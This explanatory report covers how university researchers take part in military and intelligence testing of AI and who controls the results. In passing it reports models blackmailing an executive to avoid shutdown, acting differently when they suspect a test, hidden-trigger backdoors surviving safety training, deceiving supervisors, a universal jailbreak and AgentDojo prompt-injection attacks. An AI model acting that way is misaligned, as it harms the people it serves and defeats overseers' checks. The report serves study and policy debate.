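# Academic researchers in military and intelligence evaluation of AI: participation, consent and control

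## What military evaluation of AI involves, and what consent and control mean here

Military evaluation of AI means testing AI systems for armed forces and intelligence agencies to learn what a system can do, how it fails and whether it is fit for a stated use. Armies have long tested equipment before relying on it, and most equipment has a specification to test against. A general-purpose language model has no comparable specification, because the same model may draft a memo, summarise an intercepted message or propose a plan of attack. Engineers train such a model on data instead of writing its rules by hand, so they cannot inspect the code to learn how it will behave, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Off Target* (2026). Someone has to test the model to find out, and defence agencies increasingly want university researchers to help.

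Much of the work uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. In red-teaming, which is less structured, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The systems of most interest are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### The main bodies

- The Department of Defense, which the US government has called the Department of War since 2025, buys and uses the systems.
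- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for the department's riskier research and runs AI Forge, a programme begun in 2026 to fund university-led AI research for national security.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) handles AI policy and purchasing within the department.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the department's electronic-intelligence and cyber agency, has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
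- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the intelligence agencies, and GovSignals, which hosts AI Forge's website, lists it among the programme's sponsors.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds research at American universities, is DARPA's partner in AI Forge.
- CAISI, which took the name CAISSI in 2026, is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, by the account in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).
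- Scale AI, a San Francisco company, builds tests for both the Department of Defense and CAISSI.

### Four reasons to test a model

Evaluators who test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack want to know the most it can do, and the safeguards in the public version can interfere with the test. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. In the United States, the results of such testing now inform a formal decision. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give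 the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing power, so the company still decides whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

A model may pose no such danger and still be useless to an intelligence analyst, which is a question of mission fitness. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Report Summarization* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, tested whether a small model could summarise government reports while running on an agency's own machines to prevent leaks. The researchers wanted to publish, so they used papers from the US National Archives in place of sensitive documents. About 36% of the model's summaries were junk, such as scraps of computer code. Further training on archive papers cut the share to 15%, although among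 the summaries that made sense, the original model's kept slightly closer to the topics of the source. The model is tiny and old by the standards of late 2026, and the numbers now matter less than the method.

A more recent test shows how much harder it is to measure fitness when the task calls for judgment. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models packets of ten to twelve invented staff documents. Each model had to write the brief in which a military staff sets out its problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts had drawn up 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and an AI judge marked the briefs against them. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main set of models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated outright in one document and 33% for points the model had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. The benchmark contains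 no human-written briefs, so it can't show whether the models are worse than a human staff. The planners who checked a sample of the marking agreed with one another only moderately (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). NSPDI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, tested a narrower skill, reasoning about data that change over time. Its *Testing Time* covers 13 models and reports that many AI systems struggle with the sequencing that intelligence analysis depends on.

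Fitness results matter most to the officials who decide whether to buy a model and the commanders who decide which tasks to give it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, proposes in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* that the department require fitness tests before awarding a contract and teach its procurement officers to interpret the scores.

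Testing for resistance to attack examines what an enemy might do to a model, such as poisoning its training data. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes other attacks in which an outsider recovers training data or copies a model's behaviour using only ordinary access to its answers. Hidden triggers may be the most awkward case. In an experiment that CNAS recounts, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared and then to do harm. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Security officials need such results to decide whether a model may connect to a military network, and developers need them to make repairs. FAS proposes that a unit inside the department do the red-teaming, arguing that outside vendors are unlikely to match its knowledge of classified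 threats. If that is right, it limits what a university team without clearances can contribute.

The remaining purpose is to study how a model behaves in a simulated crisis. In the military version, researchers have a model advise a government in an invented confrontation that unfolds turn by turn, and record whether it recommends restraint, threats or force. CNAS also describes a similar civilian experiment, in which Anthropic put leading models in a made-up company with access to its email. In one scenario, the models learned of an executive's affair and regularly used it as blackmail to avoid being shut down. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, with some justification. A further difficulty is that models tend to behave better when they suspect a test. On some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspicion more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor.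 Commanders and policymakers need these results to decide how much authority to give a model, for instance whether it may only advise or may also act.

### Dual use, and why a test is not quite a weapon

Dual-use research or technology can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both protection and harm. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI produced with CAISSI, concerns the second sense. One of DualChem's researchers gave the example of making a protein, where the same process can yield a good material or a bad one, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use.

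Khlaaf and colleagues think that policymakers have focused too much on hypothetical chemical or biological weapons and too little on the other two dangers. Armed forces already want commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, none of which requires specialist knowledge of chemistry.

Tests are dual-use too. Defenders can use a list of the intrusions a model can carry out to decide what to patch, and attackers can use the same list to choose a model.

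In simple terms, someone who evaluates a military model is not helping to build a weapon, because an evaluator produces a finding, which may be that nobody should use the system. Such findings are valuable because, as CNAS points out, if a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at hitting them. Critics of military AI also want testing. Khlaaf and colleagues complain that promoters of military AI have neglected to check systems against specific, falsifiable claims about what they are fit to do.

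The question is harder to answer once a finding goes back to the people who build or buy the system. The US Army War College, describing a military benchmark of its own, says it lets developers identify a model's strengths and weaknesses, and a developer who knows a weakness can fix it. In one MA-Bench scenario, the United States declares a no-fly zone off Cuba while its staff prepares, on order, for regime change. A model that improves at this task is better at planning military operations, whatever the test's makers intended. The Carnegie Mellon team tested a model and improved it in the same paper. Sponsors are open about wanting this effect. DARPA hypothesises on its *AI Forge* programme page that the research can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. Supporters who shared *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on the forum LessWrong welcomed it as a step towards getting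 alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) into military applications.

Testing a system is different from building one, but that distinction does not settle much by itself. Two researchers can run the same test, one for a regulator who may forbid the system and the other for a contractor who will tune it. Only the first has a strong claim to have stayed out of weapons work.

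### Open, controlled and classified work

Who can receive a result depends first on how secret the work is. American rules distinguish three levels. Open work, much of which US policy calls fundamental research, can be published without restriction. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is not classified but has restrictions on its handling and release. By law, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified information.

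| Level | For a professor | For a foreign student | For a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Publishes without asking the government | Can normally join on the same terms as anyone else | Can read the paper and often rerun the test |
| Controlled unclassified | Needs no clearance, but must use approved computer systems and usually needs the agency's agreement before release | Often cannot join, because some categories, such as export-controlled technical data, are off limits to most foreign nationals without a licence | Sees at most a version that the agency has approved |
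| Classified | Needs a clearance and a secure room, and must submit later writing on the subject for government review | In practice cannot join, since clearances go to citizens with rare exceptions | Sees nothing unless the government declassifies it |

A single line of research can involve all of them. A professor may publish a method, and an agency may then apply it to secret documents and classify the scores. The cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is itself secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that this secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that academics and journalists will not be able to tell where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently.

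The legal level does not fully predict what a reader will see. CAISI is a civilian body that used to publish its assessments, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop issuing public reports, as the Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Evaluators can also have scientific reasons to withhold material. According to FedScoop, Scale AI withholds DualChem's data because models can learn the answers to widely shared tests.

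### Control over the question, the publication and the use

In this report, consent means agreeing to take part in a project or to let others use one's work or data, and control means the power to decide what happens in the project and to its results. A professor can consent to a project by willingly signing a contract that gives her no control over it.

Control over the question means deciding what to test, and sponsors often hold most of it. The government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject after Scale AI asked where to begin. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out research challenges for the programme of the same name, drawing on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. University teams may then propose projects that address these challenges, with a good deal of freedom over method but less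 over the agenda.

Control over publication means deciding whether, when and in what form others see the results. A sponsor gains some of this control through pre-publication review, which gives it the right to read, delay or block a text. The executive order on cyber testing leaves outsiders even less control, since officials share assessments with researchers only "as appropriate".

End use is what the final user does with a method, test, dataset or finding after its makers have handed it over or published it. Researchers usually have the least control over end use, and freedom to publish tends to weaken that control further. MA-Bench's scenarios, marking schemes and scoring software are public, so any army can now use them to measure its planning models. To keep some control over end use, researchers would have to withhold something or bind the recipient by contract or licence, and open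 science discourages both.

### Whose consent may matter

The question of consent arises for the researcher who signs, her team and her university. A grant that one professor accepts can shape the work of doctoral students and engineers who never signed it. The university is normally the legal party to the contract and may speak for everyone. When DARPA and NSF asked what universities could offer AI Forge, the research office that issued the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* notice gathered material from across the campus for one coordinated reply. Some universities have refused military work in advance through a civil clause, a rule that their research must serve only civilian or peaceful purposes. Others might use an institutional veto, a formal power to stop a particular project because of its likely military use.

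When researchers test people and machines together, the people are study participants. FAS cites a DARPA programme on autonomous air combat in which expert test pilots could override the system and often did so too early, because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The pilots' reactions were part of the programme's findings, which gives people in their position a claim to be asked for their consent.

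Other people contribute without knowing it. Commercial models learn from personal information that companies have scraped from the internet or bought from data brokers, and Khlaaf and colleagues warn that the same information can be used for surveillance and target lists. People who write published reports are in a similar but less serious position. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark whose stated uses include intelligence analysis, takes its 5,525 question-and-answer pairs from 415 reports by other organisations, including humanitarian reports. Those who published the reports presumably wanted people to read them, but that does not necessarily mean they agreed to let their work help test an intelligence tool, and copyright law resolves only part of that question.

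## How university researchers take part today

An academic can test AI for defence and intelligence agencies under a research contract, as an employee of a laboratory that does restricted work, or by publishing a test that an agency later uses. These routes differ greatly in how much the academic decides, who supplies the model and who receives the result. AI Forge is the newest route and has the fullest public record.

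### What AI Forge asks universities to study

The White House called for the programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, asking DARPA, with NSF and CAISI, to advance interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working while someone attacks it). DARPA argues that companies neglect the military side of these problems because it has no immediate commercial payoff. That argument is more convincing for stopping an AI agent from carrying secrets between classification levels, which few customers will pay for, than for making agents resist attack, which every company that sells them wants.

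The programme involves universities because their resources differ from those of companies. Marge (2026), who manages it for DARPA, writes in *Frontier AI for National Security* that companies have enormous computing power but a tight focus, while universities have a broad focus but little computing power. Risky research that needs both a broad focus and a lot of computing power tends not to happen in either place.

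The agenda came out of the January 2026 workshop. Marge lists the AI companies, the agencies' AI chiefs, NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI, but no universities. NSF seems comfortable with this arrangement. Its assistant director for technology, Erwin Gianchandani, said in April that military and intelligence agencies' use cases may help drive the research agenda, and that it is then up to those agencies to use the outputs, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Wartime Budget Without an Innovation Strategy*.

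The workshop led to fifteen challenges, five for each of the three research areas. They include tracing a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, building secure enclosures for AI agents, and limiting the damage from poisoned training data. Two of the fifteen are about testing.

In its challenge on predictive evaluation, DARPA asks for tests whose results indicate how an agent will perform in use. It considers fixed benchmarks bad at this because they leave out the complexity of real operations and because a capable agent may learn that it is being tested. It proposes interfering with the agent while it works. A tester might have an agent plan supply deliveries in a simulation, then close a road or feed it a false report. The agent might recover, stop to ask for help, or carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. Because the tester made the change deliberately, she is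 more likely to identify what caused a failure than if she had only watched.

DARPA also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, which an average score hides. Estimating them by simple repetition takes many trials. If an agent completes *n* independent trials without a catastrophe, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of catastrophic failure is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials would put that limit at one in a hundred missions, and lowering it to one in ten thousand would take about thirty thousand trials. The trials also have to resemble the missions, and DARPA doubts that present tests do. Evaluators would do better to search for the conditions that produce a failure than to repeat trials until one occurs. Their findings would go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use.

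The challenge on credible benchmarking covers systems under attack. Suppose one team reports that 5% of attacks on a model succeed and another reports 40%. The comparison means little if the first team allowed one attempt and the second allowed a thousand, or if only the second team's attacker could adjust to the defences. DARPA wants an agreed classification of attacks, common measures of performance against attackers who adapt, and realistic threat models, which specify what an attacker knows, wants and can do. It also wants tests that others can repeat, so that officials who certify a system can defend their decision.

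### Money, selection and progress so far

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information issued to universities on 1 June 2026, described "Project Ventures", university-led projects that would cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards annually. Universities had three weeks to reply, and nearly 130 did. DARPA takes this as validation of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme, but that reading is generous, because a reply committed a university to nothing and put it on a list of institutions that the programme might fund.

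The administrator is Riverside Research, a nonprofit. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the procedure:

1. Riverside Research sends the call for proposals to universities in the forum, the programme's membership body.
2. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge.
3. A Governing Council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-lead, chooses teams for a Pitch Day and then picks the winners.
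4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for twelve months and demonstrates its results to the council.

The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads, half the upper figure DARPA had suggested in June. The lead researcher must give the project at least a fifth of their working time, and citizenship rules limit who can lead. New calls should come about every six months.

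Researchers ask for cloud computing and model credits separately from the project budget. Otherwise, the cost of running frontier models would use up much of a university grant. Credits usually let a researcher send a model questions and record its answers, which is enough for a benchmark. Much interpretability research also needs access to the model's internal workings, which credits alone do not normally provide.

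AI companies take part at several stages. They helped to define the challenges, and in Marge's diagram of the programme they form a scientific advisory board. DARPA also shares universities' replies to its June request with government staff, and with the companies' national security representatives once they join the forum. Finished work circulates under a shared open-source licence. DARPA tells companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems and draw on university talent. Involving them makes sense because they know their models better than anyone else. But a company has little incentive to propose a test that its own model will fail, and a university team that depends on company credits may hesitate to embarrass that company. The council's choice of projects will show how serious this problem is.

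So far there is little to judge. GovSignals reported that the first cycle had closed to applicants by 27 August, and that month it counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The institutions include Harvard, MIT, Howard University and the military academy at West Point. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a second set of challenges but no winners. DARPA may have made awards without announcing them.

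The second set has nine challenges instead of fifteen, and AI assurance is now a separate research area with two challenges. One is to maintain a defensible case for trusting a system as conditions change. The other is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, a topic the first cycle placed under interpretability. Credible benchmarking no longer has its own heading, so a researcher who spent the summer on a benchmarking proposal might have to rewrite it. That is a drawback of letting sponsors revise the agenda twice a year, but AI changes fast enough to justify frequent revision.

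MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* reported in October that the Defense Department puts AI Forge at $40 million. If all of it went to projects at the first-cycle cap, it would fund 26, so most of the institutions in the forum will probably never lead a project.

### Ordinary research awards from DARPA and IARPA

A conventional award can give researchers more say in what they study. DARPA gave $1.8 million to a team from the University of Maryland and New York University to develop benchmarks for language models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. The team is studying whether a model gives stable answers when someone rephrases the question, can handle tasks unlike those in its training, and resists attempts to trick it. The researchers are also trying to improve that resistance.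 They treat the model's decisions as a step-by-step conversation and use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to keep the model on its intended goals.

Soheil Feizi, one of the professors, says that real failures of AI systems inspired the project. The university's examples of possible harm are faulty legal and medical advice, and Feizi expects benefits in healthcare, finance and education. Only DARPA's name in the announcement suggests a military use. The announcement may still describe the work fairly, because a test of whether answers stay consistent is much the same for a hospital as for an army. The lack of military references also means that a student could join such a project without thinking much about the sponsor's purposes.

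IARPA has organised some of its testing as a contest. Its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, tested ways to detect hidden triggers like those in the Anthropic experiment described earlier. Evaluators trained large numbers of models and planted triggers in some of them. Research teams, several of them from universities, wrote software to identify the models with triggers and submitted it to a NIST server. The server ran the software on models the teams had never seen, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The academics chose their own methods, but IARPA set the problem and its evaluators supplied the models. Keeping the test models hidden helps prevent researchers from tuning a method to the test, a common weakness of academic benchmarks.

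In October the Defense Department, under its Department of War name, announced a scheme that will pair academic teams more closely with the armed services' laboratories to work on problems that matter to military commands. The scheme covers science in general, but AI testing would fit easily. A professor in such a pairing would presumably learn more about the work's intended use than the Maryland team needs to know, and have less freedom to choose the problem.

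### CAISSI's tests of unreleased models

Tests of models that the public can't use require the developer's cooperation. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. The agreements provide for government testing before a model's release and for further testing and research afterwards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

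Evaluators from across the government may take part, often using the reduced-safeguard versions described earlier. They give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of specialists from different agencies convened by CAISI. Developers also learn from the tests, since one stated aim of the agreements is to encourage them to improve their products voluntarily.

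The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but there is no public evidence that outside academics take part. NIST mentions only government evaluators and describes the taskforce as interagency. A professor with a clearance might be advising the evaluators, or working for the government while on leave from a university, without public disclosure. But the present evidence does not support citing CAISI's classified testing as an example of academic participation.

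The White House has meanwhile gained more influence over the centre's agenda. The administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. Together with the June order to stop publishing reports, this leaves academics with less access to the results than they had at the start of the year.

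Academics can more easily join the centre's open work on methods. On 24 November, CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it, and researchers usually measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the system. Anyone may comment, but CAISSI decides what to do with the comments. In March, Edwards reported, CAISI had begun working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work well, an outside team might one day be able to test a model without inspecting it or showing the developer the test questions.

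Universities can also join the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a body of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. It has about 280 members and was looking for more in May, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Its six task groups include one on testing and evaluation and another on chemical and biological security. NIST admits suitable organisations in the order they apply. Membership may be less useful than it sounds. The consortium dates from 2024, but NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments when FedScoop reported on it.

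### Laboratories that universities run for the government

AI Forge excludes the university laboratories with the most experience of secret work. These laboratories work largely for government sponsors and usually have secure buildings, long-term contracts and full-time research staff who are not professors. Some are university-affiliated research centres, such as Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). The others are federally funded research and development centres, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

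Some of their work on AI evaluation is public. APL wrote open-source software for TrojAI that plants hidden triggers in models so that researchers can test their detectors on them. Lincoln Laboratory developed MAITE for a testing programme at the Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO. MAITE is an open software library that lets testing tools from different makers work with the same models and datasets. The Software Engineering Institute ran the summarisation study described earlier. ARLIS serves intelligence and security agencies in particular.

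Outsiders can cite only projects that are fit for publication, so these examples may overstate how much of the laboratories' work is open tools, and they give little indication of the amount or nature of the restricted work. In a restricted project, the sponsor typically sets the problem, provides or approves the data and receives the report. The laboratory's staff can offer realistic documents and conversations with the people who will use the system, which a campus team can't. In exchange, they accept limits on whom they can tell about their findings.

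MeriTalk reported that the Defense Department now plans to judge these centres more by research outcomes than by spending and activity. The Department of War release promises measures suited to each institution's mission, beginning with a small pilot. The effect on evaluators will depend largely on what counts as an outcome. A laboratory that advises its sponsor to reject a faulty system has done its job, but that result is harder to present as an achievement than a system that reaches the troops.

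### Britain's two laboratories

British academics can work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a body set up specifically for AI and national security. The government announced it in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million. It brings together GCHQ (the signals-intelligence agency), the defence ministry's science laboratory, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI). Like AI Forge, it puts university researchers and security agencies in one programme and is meant to draw in industry. But its universities were named as partners from the start, whereas American universities applied to AI Forge after agencies and companies had set the agenda.

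The AI Security Institute is part of the civilian science and technology ministry and tests frontier models with its own staff. Outside academics can compete for grants, such as those from its Challenge Fund, which offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000 each, much less per project than AI Forge. These grants pay for research on AI security but do not by themselves give recipients a role in the institute's tests of unreleased models.

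Even the institute's access has limits. In April 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In only six hours, its experts also found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards on a wide range of requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That may understate the value of the test, since OpenAI did act on the finding. Still, the company controlled what the testers could examine and made the decision to release the model. A university team with less expertise and no official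 standing would probably not get better terms.

### Published tests that agencies adopt

A researcher can contribute to government testing without signing anything. In January 2025, for example, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich and their collaborators, to study how easily an attacker could take over an AI agent. AgentDojo gives the agent everyday jobs, such as handling email or bank payments, and hides malicious instructions in the material the agent reads. Government testers repaired some faults in the benchmark and added new attacks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest original attack. The testers published their changes, so researchers benefited too.

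That was a civilian agency working openly, but a military or intelligence agency can download the same code, run it on a secret model and tell nobody. The academic may never learn about the test. In that case, she cannot object if the agency misreads her benchmark, for example by treating a pass on invented banking tasks as proof that an agent is safe on a military network.

Academic participation is hard to count because, although contracts and grants are announced, agencies can also download university research and leave almost no public record. They might therefore rely on this research far more than the list of funded projects suggests.

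| Route | Who pays | Who sets the question | Who supplies the model | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | Agencies and AI companies set the challenges; university teams propose projects | The programme offers cloud access and model credits | The Governing Council and forum members, under an open licence |
| DARPA or IARPA research award | The agency | The agency sets the aim; researchers often shape the project | Researchers or the programme's evaluators | The agency and, for open work, the public |
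| CAISSI's tests of unreleased models | The US government | Government officials | The developer | Government and the developer; academics have no documented part in classified tests |
| NIST consortium | Members contribute their own expertise | NIST, through six task groups | Depends on the task | NIST, with little public record so far |
| University-run government laboratory | Mainly defence and intelligence sponsors | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor or the laboratory | The sponsor, and the public if the sponsor agrees |
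| Laboratory for AI Security Research (Britain) | The British government, which also seeks industry money | Government and its university partners | Depends on the project | The partners and, for open work, the public |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | The British government | The institute; grant applicants propose their own projects | The developer, for tests before release | Government and the developer, with some results made public |
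| Published academic test | Whoever funded the original research | The researcher | The agency that runs the test | The agency, which need not tell the researcher |

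## The case for taking part, and the conditions its defenders set

Supporters of academic participation usually reason from what would happen without it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use advanced AI models whatever academics decide.
2. The companies that develop the models should not be the only judges of them.
3. Academics have skills and independence that the agencies lack.

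C: If academics abstain, the agencies will therefore use the same models with worse testing.

Few people defend every step. The conclusion also assumes that officials act on bad results, which is a separate dispute.

### Armed forces will use the models anyway

DARPA treats military use of AI as already under way, and its report on the AI Forge challenges begins by describing AI's entry into "warfighting functions". CNAS notes that the Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and treats imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. China's army is looking to use language models across its command and intelligence systems, so American officials are unlikely to pause alone.

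Some people in alignment research start from a similar premise. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, agrees with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that trying to halt AI development now would be like ordering the tides to stop. Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, and he thinks the practical question is how to guide development. He wants the government to fund neglected alignment ideas in the way DARPA funds risky technology. His colleague Mike Vaiana later shared the AI Forge announcement on LessWrong. AE Studio now runs a government-funded programme, so it has a stake in this debate.

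Rosenblatt also argues that alignment doesn't reduce a model's performance, and cites ten papers in which alignment techniques made models more accurate or useful. This helps to persuade officials who associate safety with delay. But if he is right, academics who align a military model also make it more capable, so they can't describe their work only as restraining it.

The agency sponsoring the research may also be the one that has decided a use is inevitable. One AI Forge challenge concerns systems that keep learning after the military deploys them, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A professor who thinks soldiers should not rely on these systems at all would have to make that case outside the challenge.

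### Developers should not be the only judges

The case for outside testing is easier to accept. CNAS points out that developers have conflicts of interest and that hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible signs of having the best model. Such a company finds it hard to justify moving staff and computing power to alignment, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done enough. CNAS therefore wants the government to develop ways to evaluate models that don't rely solely on developers' claims.

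Another of CNAS's reasons for wanting several evaluators is that one competent team may draw out a dangerous behaviour that another misses when testing the same model. Teams can also catch mistakes in each other's methods. This supports independent testing in general, though, and a nonprofit or a specialist company could do it as well as a university.

### What academics can add

The government is short of AI expertise. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes its AI teams, including those at CAISI and DARPA, as typically small and overextended. Most people who know about AI security work outside government, in companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres.

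CNAS gives an example of how an agency without that expertise could do harm. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. An official might sensibly decide to reject any model that produces such reasoning. Developers would then have an incentive to train the model to stop showing it, and the deception could continue undetected. Someone who follows alignment research would be more likely to foresee this before writing the rule into a contract.

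DARPA and NSF officials make a broader claim about what universities offer. In DARPA's announcement of AI Forge, Marge describes universities as a source of deep research and future talent. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF promises that the programme will advance "AI capabilities" for national security. That is a different aim from giving the military an independent check.

The case for academic evaluators is weaker on independence than on expertise. A tenured professor does not sell the model and will probably keep her job if she embarrasses its developer, but a doctoral student may be testing the model of a company she hopes to join. An evaluator needs to know more than the agency and be more independent than the company, and not every academic will meet both requirements.

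### The arms-control version

Some researchers want academics to study military AI so that governments can limit it. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, make this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that its diplomats and inspectors are not ready for AI. Models have escalated simulated crises and deceived the people supervising them, and existing tools can't verify that a military model will not do the same. Fujimoto and Benz therefore conclude that AI researchers must help lead arms control.

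Much of their case rests on verification. A Cold War treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Scientists built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for an AI model, which may behave well only because it detects signs of a test.

Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out which parts of a military system rival states could let each other inspect, such as its code, training data or logs. They also suggest studying whether limits on computing power would restrain the most dangerous military abilities. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis to test.

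They acknowledge the obstacles. After decades of negotiation, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because so much biological research is dual-use, and they expect military AI to be harder to verify. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They argue that these difficulties make the risks more urgent, which may be true but does not make inspection possible.

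Their argument gives academics a good reason to study military AI but a weaker one to accept military contracts. An inspection method would be useful to several governments, and a civilian funder could pay for it. AI Forge is mainly about making American systems dependable. Its closest overlap with inspection is DARPA's challenge on provenance, which calls for a verifiable record of a system from training to deployment. A treaty inspector would also want such a record, but would need to be able to verify it without trusting the state that supplied it.

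### Civic duty and access

Some universities regard work on national security as part of their duty to the public. *In the Public Interest* (2002), by a faculty committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, affirmed the university's strong role in public service and said this could include helping professors serve the nation's security needs. Presumably, a society that pays for expertise and depends on its armed forces has some claim on that expertise.

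This is a reasonable argument, but it does not apply only to defence contracts. A professor also serves the public by advising Congress or publishing an unwelcome test result. The argument also does not apply in the same way to a foreign doctoral student, who may do much of the work on a project but owes the American military no particular service.

A more practical attraction is access to computing, data and engineers. Marge says that AI Forge teams will receive model credits, cloud computing and data relevant to real operations. GovSignals says that projects have no fixed limit on computing, although teams must justify their estimates. AE Studio's programme offers engineers instead. Vaiana describes pairing six alignment researchers with the company's staff for two-week sprints, some of which could lead to longer funded work.

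The operational data may be the most valuable item, because a university can buy model credits but not realistic military records. Although access does not show that the work is right, it helps the main argument, because an academic's skills are of limited use to the agencies if she can test only small models on invented tasks.

### Taking part on conditions

More cautious defenders accept the work if it stays open and separate from weapons programmes. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The group, which includes Kanaka Rajan of Harvard and a scholar at the US Army War College, focuses on weapons that use AI to choose targets or advise on lethal force. They want AI researchers involved throughout the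 regulation of these weapons, because general principles about human control do not explain how to test a system. For example, a model that has learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert.

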